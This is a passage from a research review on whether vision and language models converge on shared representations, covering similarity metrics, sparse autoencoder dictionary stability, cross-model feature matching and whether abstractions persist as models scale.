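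With 11 photographs per species, a cow's ten nearest neighbours in both models are the other ten cows, so mutual kNN is 1. With 101 photographs per species, its ten nearest neighbours in each model come from the other 100 cows, and the two lists share one cow on average.

| Photographs per species | Gallery size | Score with *k* = 10 | Score when *k* covers the species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1,100 | 1 | 1 |
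| 101 | 10,100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,001 | 100,100 | 0.01 | 1 |

The way each model organises animals does not change as the gallery grows. With *k* = 10, the score measures agreement about species when the gallery is small and about individual cows when it is large. With *k* at about 1 per cent of the gallery, it always measures agreement about species. Two vision models that both arranged cows by pose would score 1 everywhere in the table.

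Real models seem to share more than this. In the example, the score with *k* = 10 falls in proportion as the gallery grows. The gallery of 15 million is nearly 15,000 times as large as the original, but the real score fell only 17-fold. The models may also agree on finer groups, such as breeds of cow, or some duplicates may have remained. In the examples that Koepke and colleagues display, most matches that survive in large galleries are near-duplicates, such as a crop shifted by a few pixels. It is therefore unclear how much of the 0.008 reflects agreement on finer groups.

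The score of 0.008 is also about 12,000 times the chance level of 10 in 15 million. Koepke and colleagues give a multiple of about 800, which fits the chance level for a million pictures. They argue that the multiple doesn't matter, because identical representations would agree at every level of detail. That seems right if the question is whether the models have converged on one representation. But a score so far above chance is evidence against the idea that the models share only a handful of broad categories.

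This also changes how we should read the calibrated results of Gröger and colleagues, who found that neighbourhood agreement kept its trend while global similarity mostly lost it. They too used ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures, so Koepke and colleagues suggest that both findings concern the same coarse overlap and that the apparent local agreement was not very local.

### Newer language models

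If the Platonic hypothesis is right, agreement should keep rising as models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested this on the original 1,024 pictures with 55 language models, 19 from the earlier experiments and 36 newer ones, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a straight line relating the older models' benchmark performance to their agreement with DINOv2. They then checked how well the line predicted the newer models' agreement, using *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as good as the newer models' average, and negative for worse ones.

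| Benchmark | Ability tested | *R*², older models | *R*², newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wikitext | Predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| ARC | Science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logic | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The trend partly continued on the two benchmarks closest to predicting text. On the other four, models that outperformed the best older model did not agree more with DINOv2. The trend also did not hold for recent models without extra training to follow instructions or to reason, so such training does not explain the result. When Koepke and colleagues measured agreement using RSA or CKA instead of mutual kNN, the trend did not hold on any of the six benchmarks.

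A negative *R*² means that the old line no longer fits, but agreement could still be rising. GSM8K is a particularly weak test because Huh and colleagues had already noticed that its relationship with agreement was not linear. However, smoothed curves through the RSA and CKA scores of all 55 models do flatten out, so the levelling-off does not depend on fitting a straight line.

A more serious limitation is that only the language models improved. The vision model, DINOv2, stayed fixed, which may limit how closely any language model can match it. The levelling-off appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, but the hypothesis predicts convergence when vision and language models both improve. Koepke and colleagues leave that test to future work.

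### Several captions, video and sound

The PMI argument depends on a one-to-one match between pictures and sentences, which real data do not have. In the Wikipedia collection, about a quarter of the pictures have more than one caption, and 7 per cent of the captions belong to more than one picture ("coat of arms" is a common one).

Koepke and colleagues tested the effect with a dataset containing up to 12 generated pictures per caption and up to 11 generated captions per picture. Mutual kNN with *k* = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added pictures per caption, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions per picture.

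These falls mostly reflect a flaw in the score rather than a lack of convergence. When a caption has 12 pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours are likely to be other pictures made from the same caption. In the language model, that caption's nearest neighbours are captions of other pictures, so the two lists hardly overlap even if the models agree about everything else. CKA and RSA scores barely changed on the same data. Koepke and colleagues accept that this result concerns the method and not the models.

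They also compared language models with one video model, using 100,000 clips, and one audio model, using 100,000 recordings. As with pictures, agreement fell in larger galleries when *k* was small and fixed, and held steady when *k* was 1 per cent of the gallery. In a gallery of about a thousand, better language models agreed slightly more with the video model but no more with the audio model. The audio captions were short, which may explain the lack of a trend.

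The evidence on sound is thin. It involves a single audio model, and Koepke and colleagues did not compare sound with pictures. Huh and colleagues cite Ngo and Kim, who found that audio models roughly match language models after a linear transformation. This is a weaker kind of agreement because, as with encoding scores, the transformation is fitted.

### Coarse and fine structure

Koepke and colleagues studied what text and image models share using ImageNet pictures, whose 1,000 categories let them separate differences between categories from differences within one. Gemini wrote captions for each picture, ranging from fewer than 15 words to more than 1,000. The researchers then calibrated the scores and compared the agreement between text and images with a ceiling, the agreement between two good vision models that process the same pictures.

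Agreement between text and images reached 83 to 92 per cent of the ceiling when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent when measured by RSA. The gap arises because CKA largely ignores the weaker directions of variation, which affect the order of distances that RSA compares.

Koepke and colleagues confirmed this by keeping only the strongest directions in each representation. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B peaked at 0.75 with the top three directions, which supplied 80 per cent of the weight in CKA, and fell to 0.55 as the researchers restored the others. In the same test, RSA fell by only 0.02 between two vision models and barely changed between two language models. The weaker directions therefore contain structure that models of one modality share with each other but not with models of the other.

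Longer generated captions closed part of the gap between text and images, raising RSA on the original Wikipedia pictures from 0.48 to 0.64, but the gains stopped at around 250 words. Language models given the same captions agreed with each other at 0.92 to 0.99 at every length. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap exists because each modality represents fine structure consistently but organises it in its own way. They compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of an *Umwelt*, the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it.

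Organisation could explain a plateau at 250 words, but so could a limit on what text easily conveys about a picture. Even a thousand words may not convey the exact texture of a coat or the angle of a head, and a caption writer who runs out of important things to mention will add details that make little difference to a vision model.

The figures also fit poorly with a simple story in which models agree on categories and disagree within them:

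| What RSA compares | Agreement between text and images, as a share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| Category averages | about 84% |
| Pictures within one category | 77–85% |
| All individual pictures | 51–58% |

Each share is relative to its own ceiling, so the rows cannot be used to compare absolute agreement. Still, the share is lowest when all individual pictures are compared, and about 99.9 per cent of those pairs come from two different categories. If the models disagreed mainly about how to arrange pictures within a category, the middle row would be expected to be the lowest. The models seem to disagree most about how a particular picture relates to pictures of other things, such as whether this cow is more like that camel or that tractor. Averaging over a category cancels much of this disagreement.

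The ceiling is also hard to interpret because two models of the same modality usually have more in common than modality. DINOv2 and DINOv3, one of the pairs used for the ceiling, are successive versions of one self-supervised model, and language models from different developers learn from much of the same web text. Part of the gap between cross-modal and same-modality agreement may therefore come from differences in training data or objective. DINOv2 and CLIP make a better comparison because their training differed more. Their score is lower but fairly stable, which suggests that modality accounts for much of the gap but not all of it.

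Coarse agreement also does not show which abstractions the models share. A caption such as "a cow in a meadow" mentions both the animal and the ground, and grouping examples by either one can produce much the same neighbours. Showing that both models had learned the concept of a cow would require captioned pictures of cows in unusual places.

### Information that only one modality carries

Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, built artificial data in which they could control how much two modalities had in common. Each example had some features that appeared in both modalities and some that appeared in only one. The label always depended on the same number of features, but the researchers varied how many of these appeared in only one modality. They trained a separate network on each modality and compared the two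 networks' representations with CKA.

The highest CKA that any pair of networks reached fell as the label depended more on private features. In some versions, the researchers also passed the second modality through a random-looking but reversible transformation, which kept the information but greatly changed its form. When the modalities shared most of the relevant information, deeper networks could largely undo the transformation, and agreement rose with depth. When much of the information was private, extra depth helped far less, because even a stronger model cannot recover information that its data do not contain.

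Tjandrasuwita and colleagues then degraded the Wikipedia pairs by deleting characters from the captions or replacing pixels with noise. The highest agreement between language models and DINOv2 fell as the damage increased. This result is harder to interpret, because damaged inputs are also unlike the models' training data, and that alone could lower agreement.

They also found that agreement correlated with better performance when the modalities carried mostly the same information, but not when most of the information was private to one modality. *To Align or Not to Align* (2025) adds a causal test by training pairs of networks under varying pressure to agree. When the task depended mainly on private information, both networks became steadily less accurate as the pressure increased. Doing well at such a task depends on information that a network's counterpart in another modality lacks, so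 we should not expect more capable networks to agree in every domain.

### Matching pictures to words without pairs

All of these comparisons start from known pairs of pictures and captions. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) asked whether the image and text representations are similar enough to recover the pairs when none are given.

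Suppose a vision model has sorted unlabelled pictures into three groups, two close together and the third far away. In a language model, "cat" and "dog" are close together and "aeroplane" is far away, so the distant group is probably aeroplanes. To tell the cats from the dogs, we would match the remaining group that is closer to the aeroplanes with the word that is closer to "aeroplane".

Schnaus and colleagues do this for more categories. They average the representations of all the pictures in a category and of several descriptions of it. They then look for the assignment *π* of descriptions to categories that minimises

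Σᵢⱼ *l*(*X*ᵢⱼ, *Y*π(i)π(j)),

where *X*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of categories *i* and *j* in the vision model, *Y* holds the corresponding similarities in the language model, and *l* measures how much two similarities differ. Ten categories have 3,628,800 possible assignments, which a computer can check one by one. With more categories the number soon becomes unmanageable, so they developed a method for finding good approximate answers.

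Tests of 33 vision models and 27 language models on four datasets produced matches well above chance in many cases. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reports that the best result on a ten-category problem was a perfect match. A classifier that used this method and never saw a labelled picture correctly classified 51.1 per cent of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten categories, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

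This is good evidence that the models share some structure, since nobody used known pairs to fit a map between them. But the accuracy varied greatly with the choice of categories, and Schnaus and colleagues developed a way to pick sets of categories that were likely to match. Using category averages also removes the differences among individual pictures, and Koepke and colleagues found less agreement on those differences. They also object that the matching results come from restricted settings and do not scale to realistic data.

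A preliminary check by Schnaus and colleagues also calls for some caution. When they shuffled a growing share of the correct pairs, agreement between the models fell steadily, as expected if correct pairs have more similar relations than incorrect ones. They report that agreement also falls this way for networks with random weights, so some of the correspondence may exist before any learning, perhaps because even an untrained network gives similar outputs for similar inputs.

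### The defence of convergence

Huh and colleagues expected limits on how far representations of text and images can agree. They asked whether language can describe the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and how a picture could express "I believe in the freedom of speech". For such cases they proposed a weaker hypothesis, in which the information shared by the two inputs and the capacity of each model limit agreement. To test the effect of information, they had a language model summarise detailed captions to different lengths. Representations of the longer summaries agreed better with those of the vision models.

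The results on gallery size and caption length are compatible with this weaker hypothesis. Huh and colleagues suggested that the limit might not matter in practice, since CLIP does well on many purely visual tasks even though its training rewards only what pictures and captions share. Koepke and colleagues take their results to show that it does matter. The answer depends on the purpose. Models can evidently sort pictures into categories despite the limit, but it is a reason not to use a text model as a complete substitute for a vision model.

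Defenders can also argue that coarse agreement still counts. Language models and vision models agree on broad categories far more than chance would allow, even though nothing in a language model's training requires it to group things as a vision model does. This coarse agreement may even be what matters for the natural abstraction hypothesis, since a good abstraction of a cow discards much of what distinguishes one cow from another. The lack of finer agreement is a bigger problem for the Platonic hypothesis, which concerns the whole pattern of distances, including those among individual cows.

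In January 2026, before the larger experiments appeared, Phillip Isola, the senior author of the Platonic paper, defended this emphasis on what models have in common. "The endeavor of science is to find the universals," he told Quanta Magazine, adding that differences between models have less explanatory power. Efros thinks the differences are more informative. Their dispute is partly about which question to ask, and that can't be settled by measuring similarity.

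Brian Cheung, another of the original authors, has since helped investigate which pictures produce agreement between vision and language models. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) rotated the representations of four large vision models onto a common average and measured how far each model's representation of each picture was from that average. Agreement with language models was up to twice as high for pictures on which the vision models agreed as for pictures on which they disagreed. Leaving out the quarter of pictures on which the vision models disagreed most raised agreement for every pair of vision and language models tested.

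This supports the idea that some inputs have a structure that capable models find regardless of modality. But Hosseini and colleagues used the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs and ten neighbours, so their result does not show the effect of a larger gallery. They also do not identify what the pictures that produce agreement have in common. If those pictures show a single familiar object against a plain background, the finding would mostly confirm that models agree on easy cases.

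Ramidi and Scharp accept that models of different modalities share structure but deny that this structure must belong to reality. It might come from the methods that produce the representations, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth. A human source is especially plausible for text and images, because people choose what to photograph and what to write about. Replacing pictures with captions changes the form of the data but keeps many of those choices.

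## How feature dictionaries depend on the data they are trained on

Similarity scores compare whole representations, so they cannot show which abstractions two networks share. To compare individual features, researchers first have to extract them from each network, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on another network's activations. The features an SAE finds depend on its own training data and random seed, so two SAEs can produce different lists of features from the same network.

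### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers cannot identify a network's features by looking at individual neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network encodes more features than it has neurons by representing features as directions that overlap slightly. This works if only a few features are present in any one input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover those directions.

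Let *h* be the activations of one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word). The SAE's encoder turns *h* into a much longer list *z*, in which most numbers are zero, and its decoder rebuilds *h* from that list:

*z* = *σ*(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc)

*ĥ* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

Each column of *W*_dec is a direction in the original network's activation space, and together the columns form the *dictionary*. If one entry stands for cows and another for grass, the SAE might rebuild an activation vector as three times the first plus twice the second. In a typical experiment on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the SAE rebuilds each vector of 768 activations using 64 of the dictionary's 16,384 entries.

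Training minimises the loss

*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *α* *S*(*z*).

The first term is the reconstruction loss, and the second is a penalty for using many entries. In the original ReLU type, *S* is the sum of the numbers in *z*. The newer TopK type needs no penalty because *σ* keeps only the *k* largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Neither type uses labels. After training, researchers work out what an entry stands for, usually by looking at the text that activates it most.

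The penalty that favors using few entries makes the SAE's dictionary depend on its training text. Suppose a language model has separate directions for cows and grass, at right angles and equally strong, but every passage used to train the SAE mentions both or neither. Using two entries of strength 1 gives a penalty of 2. A single merged entry rebuilds the same activations with a penalty of √2 (about 1.41), so the SAE does better by merging two features that are separate in the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate features that always occur together.

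*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives the broader condition that, in an optimal dictionary, no entry is active only when some other entry is. If the text discusses cows in many settings but pastures only in connection with cows, a dictionary with one entry for cows in pastures and another for cows elsewhere would do better than one with a general cow entry and a separate pasture entry. Dorrell found that real SAEs met such conditions on their own training data but increasingly failed them on datasets less similar to it.

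### A feature that one dictionary missed

Chat models refuse many harmful requests, and earlier research traced this behaviour to a single *refusal direction*. Researchers compute it by subtracting a model's average activations after harmless instructions from its average activations after harmful ones. The calculation does not use an SAE, so the direction provides a rare test of whether a dictionary has missed something known to be in the model.

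In 2024, researchers trained two ReLU SAEs on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Each SAE had 32,768 dictionary entries and was trained on 400 million tokens. They trained one on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots.

| SAE trained on | Tested on | Average active entries | Variance explained |
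|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Chats | 57 | 81.2% |
| Web text | Chats | 75 | 75.4% |
| Chats | Web text | 71 | 74.2% |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 80.8% |

Each SAE did somewhat better on the kind of text it was trained on. The gap was much larger for refusal, where more than 32 entries from the web dictionary were needed to approximate the refusal direction better than a single entry from the chat dictionary did. The chat dictionary's most important entry was active at the end of harmful requests, while the web dictionary's had no obvious connection to refusal. The researchers also took the entry closest to the refusal direction in each dictionary and removed its direction from the model's activations. This reduced refusals more for the chat entry than for the web entry, so the chat entry also better captured something the model used.

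The researchers suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for an SAE to learn an entry for them. They also trained SAEs on the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training. An SAE trained on the base model using chats reconstructed the refusal direction more faithfully than one trained on the chat model using web text, so the training text mattered more here than the version of the model. Someone who had only the web dictionary might have concluded that the chat model had no specific refusal feature, when the dictionary had failed to isolate it.

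The experiment covered one small model and one SAE per combination, so the seed may account for some of the difference. A broader comparison of 73 SAEs trained on GPT-2 gave a similar result. The choice of text had a larger effect on which entries two dictionaries shared than the seed, the sparsity, the type of SAE or the size of the dictionary. Dictionaries that differed only in their seeds shared 55 to 85 per cent of their entries. This comparison also used a single model, and it allowed several entries in one dictionary to match the same entry in another, which can overstate agreement.

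### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025) isolated the effect of the seed by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changing only their initial weights. Their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, appeared at ICLR in 2026.

The order of the entries in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair up entries between dictionaries. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, and ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the corresponding encoder directions. They counted an entry as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value, so chance alone would almost never produce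 a match.

Two dictionaries of 131,000 entries, trained with different random seeds on Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their entries. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, two dictionaries of about 33,000 entries shared 42 per cent. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, each trained with a different seed, about 35 per cent of one dictionary's entries appeared in none of the other eight.

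Some of the unmatched entries had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Both dictionaries described the same network and came from the same text, so the country-name entry is missing from the other dictionary because of the SAE, not the network.

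Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less, whereas we would expect them to overlap more if each were an incomplete sample from one fixed list of features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a universal list of the features a model uses. Overlap also fell when they allowed more entries to be active at once, and rose with longer training. TopK SAEs were more sensitive to the seed than ReLU SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

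Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the stability of individual entries. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each entry of one dictionary had a counterpart in the others, again with a cosine of at least 0.7. The average was about 75 per cent. This is much higher than the figures for Llama and Pythia, but the dictionaries were smaller, described a different part of the network and had to match only in their decoder directions. Gerasimov and colleagues called an entry stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. They then compared different types of SAE:

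| Type of SAE | Active entries | Variance explained | Stable entries | Unstable entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

At similar sparsity, the SAE types with more stable dictionaries reconstructed activations less accurately. With more training, the share of unstable entries in the TopK SAE levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that an SAE needs more data to learn reproducible entries than to reconstruct activations well. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that a second run would learn the same entries.

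The unstable entries mattered less to the model on average. They were active on about 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable entries, and more of them responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them had little effect on the reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions. But these are average effects, and an unstable entry could still determine the output on the few tokens where it is active.

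### How spaces can match when features do not

Suppose one dictionary describes a three-dimensional region of activation space with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another describes it with (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Each set consists of three perpendicular directions, so both span the whole region. But the highest cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 2/3, just below the usual threshold of 0.7 for counting two features as the same, so by that rule the dictionaries share no features.

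Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the instability in real dictionaries has this cause. They found that the main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable entries also accounted well for the unstable entries of other dictionaries. To check that the mechanism could work, they built artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds nearly always recovered the 80 features outside the plane. Entries for the 20 features inside it reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because an SAE can divide a crowded plane in many ways.

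Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that all unstable entries arise in the same way. The shared region in GPT-2 is also large, with an effective dimension of 59 to 65 per cent of the full 768, or roughly 450 to 500 dimensions. Two dictionaries can share a region of that size and still differ on most of the concepts in it.

### Matching dictionaries across models

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to different language models. They propose that even if two models' dictionaries contain different features, the relations among the features may be similar. For example, earlier researchers had found that features for the months were arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B.

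To test this, they ran the same text through two models and paired each entry in one dictionary with the entry in the other whose activity correlated most with its own. They removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose most activating tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several entries had the same partner. This usually left 10 to 30 per cent of the pairs. They then compared the arrangement of the remaining decoder directions using RSA and SVCCA. SVCCA discards the weaker directions of variation in each set, finds the linear combinations that correlate most strongly across the two sets, and averages their correlations.

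Between the middle layers of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. RSA was only 0.195, though random pairings were close to zero. SVCCA can be high even if one feature space is a stretched version of the other, whereas a high RSA requires the distances between features to keep roughly the same order. The two spaces therefore seem to match fairly well after a linear transformation, but much less well without one.

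Lan and colleagues also compared groups of related features. Between two Pythia models, emotion features had an SVCCA similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Other groups matched less well, and between two Gemma models the similarity for country features was not statistically significant.

These results are compatible with the 30 per cent overlap in Llama, because Lan and colleagues measured how similarly two models arrange a selected set of paired features, not what share of all features the models have in common. They kept pairs that respond to some of the same words, which biases the results towards universality. The paired models also used the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and most came from the same developer. The findings are good evidence that similar models organise some concepts in similar ways, as conditional universality predicts,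 but the study did not compare models trained on very different data.

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a single SAE on three vision models at once, rather than matching separate dictionaries afterwards. The models were the self-supervised DINOv2, the image-text model SigLIP and a ViT trained to classify ImageNet pictures. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share one list of 6,144 entries. At every training step, one randomly chosen model's encoder produces the list *z*, and all three decoders are trained to reconstruct their own models' activations from it. An entry is therefore most useful if it helps reconstruct the activations of all three models.

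Thasarathan and colleagues measured reconstruction quality with *R*², where 1 is perfect. *R*² was 0.59 to 0.77 when the SAE reconstructed the activations of the model that supplied *z*, and 0.25 to 0.45 when it reconstructed another model's. The models thus share a good deal of structure, but much of each model's structure is lost when *z* comes from another model.

The shared entries included colours, dog faces, animal jaws and "bird background". All three models can thus encode a background that goes with a kind of animal, so finding an entry in several models does not show that it is safe to rely on. The SAE was trained only on ImageNet pictures, so its universal concepts are universal at most across these three models on that dataset.

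### Dictionaries of untrained networks

Two models' dictionaries might resemble each other because both reflect the text fed through the models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia language models with random weights, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

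Heap and colleagues scored each dictionary by having a language model explain a sample of its entries and then use the explanations to judge which tokens activated those entries. In many settings, entries from random networks scored about as well as entries from trained ones, especially in the larger models. Even a random network converts each token into a consistent pattern of activations, so an SAE can learn an entry for a particular word and the language model can explain it correctly. When the researchers replaced the token patterns with fresh noise at every occurrence, the scores fell to near chance.

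In trained models, dictionary entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract features, while entries from random networks responded to only one or a few tokens, even in later layers. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average explanation score does not prove that SAEs have found features the model learned, not that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

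Agreement between seeds is a better test than explanation scores of whether an entry reflects something the network learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the explanations could still score highly, but few entries were stable across seeds. Stability doesn't show that an entry is independent of the SAE's training text, because every seed used the same text. If cows and grass always appear together in that text, the training objective favours merging them in every run.

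### Making dictionaries more stable

The simplest remedy is to train several SAEs and keep the dictionary entries they share. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the entries from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the entries that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE was more stable than an ordinary TopK SAE and explained nearly as much variance.

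Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, instead changed how a single SAE learns. Each dictionary entry has one direction that the encoder uses to detect it and another that the decoder uses to rebuild it, and ordinary training lets these diverge. They force the inner product of the two directions to equal 1, which leaves the SAE fewer ways to reach a similar loss. Dictionaries trained from different seeds then agreed more, and almost no entries went unused. In most settings, the change also made it easier to remove a misleading gender signal from a profession classifier. They tested only two fairly small language models.

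Starting from the same initial values can also make dictionaries look more reproducible than they are. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the reported stability of an earlier design, the Archetypal SAE, to this effect. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, started from the same seed. Lan and colleagues used Gemma 2 dictionaries from that collection, although dictionaries for layers of different widths cannot start from identical weights, even with the same seed.

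Even a perfectly stable dictionary may not give a stable description of an input. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two encoders can share a dictionary and reconstruct equally well while activating different entries. For example, if a dictionary contains three directions in a plane, *a*, *b* and *c*, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, then *b* = *a* + *c*, so the activation *a* + *b* can also be written as 2*a* + *c*. Both descriptions use two entries, but the first includes *b* and the second includes *c*. The paper gives conditions that nearly rule out this ambiguity, including that entries which occur together are distinct enough and that no two entries always occur together. Its modified SAE was more stable and reconstructed activations more accurately than a standard TopK SAE. But the guarantee covers only the distribution of activations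 on which those conditions hold, so the ambiguity can return on new text.

All of these methods reduce the effect of the seed, but the researcher still chooses the text. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) tries to avoid outside text by training the SAE on text that the model generates. Gerasimov and colleagues report that this improved agreement between seeds. The method may not help with features that the model rarely uses in its own writing. A chat model writing freely might produce few harmful requests, so its dictionary could miss refusal, as the web dictionary did.

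## Whether abstractions found in weak models persist in stronger ones

Training a feature dictionary costs far more on a large model than on a small one, so researchers would like to study a small model once and apply what they learn to its successors. This works only if the stronger models still have the weaker model's abstractions. A feature that reappears in a second model of the same size might still be absent from one ten times larger.

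### What can happen to an abstraction

Suppose the engineer's first classifier has a grass feature. She now trains a network with many more parameters on the same photographs. There are four possible outcomes:

- *Persistence*: the larger network also has a grass feature and uses it in the same way.
- *Refinement*: the larger network has separate features for pasture, lawn and reeds, which together cover what the grass feature covered.
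- *Replacement*: the larger network has no grass feature and recognises cows by something else, such as their outline.
- *Disuse*: the larger network still encodes grass, but the ground no longer affects its answer.

She can tell these outcomes apart with two tests. The first is a linear probe, a regression trained to predict from the network's activations whether a photograph contains grass. The second is an intervention. She removes the feature's direction from the activations and checks whether the labels change. Both tests need balanced photographs, because otherwise a probe for grass could succeed by detecting cows.

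| Outcome | Probe for grass | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Succeeds with one direction | Removing it changes the labels, as in the smaller network |
| Refinement | Succeeds by combining several directions | Removing one changes the labels only for its kind of grass |
| Replacement | Fails | Altering the animal's outline changes the labels, but altering the ground does not |
| Disuse | Succeeds | Removing the feature leaves the labels unchanged |

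The probe succeeds in three of the four cases, so a successful probe shows only that the information is still there. A linear probe may fail even when the information is present, because the network encodes grass nonlinearly. Removing a feature the network uses may have no effect, because another part of the network takes over. Refinement is particularly hard to establish with sparse autoencoders, since a larger dictionary may split a feature even if the network has not changed. Most studies of weak and strong models run only one of the two tests, so they usually rule out some outcomes without identifying which one occurred.

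### The valley of confused abstractions

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes Olah's conjecture about how abstractions change as models get stronger. He pictured it as a graph of how easily people can understand a model against the model's strength. In this picture, the simplest models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are much harder to understand because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. As models approach human performance, their concepts become crisp and familiar. Beyond that point, Olah expected concepts to stay crisp but become alien to people.

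If this is right, many abstractions should be replaced at both ends of the curve. Proper concepts would replace confused substitutes as models improved beyond the valley, and alien concepts would replace the proper ones as models went far beyond human ability. Abstractions would be most likely to persist between two models near human level. Hubinger suspects that the final decline partly reflects the assumption of an unaided human overseer, and that people with AI assistance might continue to understand models far beyond human ability.

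Hubinger's evidence is that InceptionV1, an image classifier, was easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. A later forum post, *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, asks whether the curve applies to language models. It quotes Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, who doubts that it does. Tiny image models are hard to interpret, he says, but single-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones. The post responds that these tiny language models may be at the simple end of the curve and today's large ones still in the valley. That makes the conjecture hard to test, because without an independent measure of a model's position on the curve, almost any observation fits.

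The person who drew the graph also replied, asking people not to take it too seriously. It came from a talk in about 2017 and was meant to convey a vague intuition. It was based on qualitative observations that a network for handwritten digits is easy to understand with no hidden layer and very hard to understand with one, while AlexNet is clearer and InceptionV1 clearer still. They suggested several explanations besides confused concepts. Weaker vision models may have overfitted their smaller datasets, or stronger ones may have less superposition, which would make individual neurons look cleaner. The pattern may also be peculiar to vision. For language models, they consider superposition the main factor.

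*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann et al., 2023) provides evidence against the rising part of the curve. Zimmermann and colleagues collected more than 120,000 human responses about 767 units in nine vision models, and found that neither larger models nor larger datasets made units easier to interpret. None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest seemed harder. GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, so the clearest example in Olah's comparison may have been a peak instead of a point on a rising trend.

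That result concerns single units, and a network may have clear features that no single unit represents. Interpretability also doesn't show whether abstractions persist, because two networks could share a feature that people find baffling in both, or have equally clear features for different things. Researchers have to compare the models directly to find out.

### The same algorithm in different parts

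Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for the same circuits in language models of different sizes. They used Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text, with 154 snapshots of each saved during training. They compared behaviour across models with up to 12 billion parameters, and circuits across models with 70 million to 2.8 billion.

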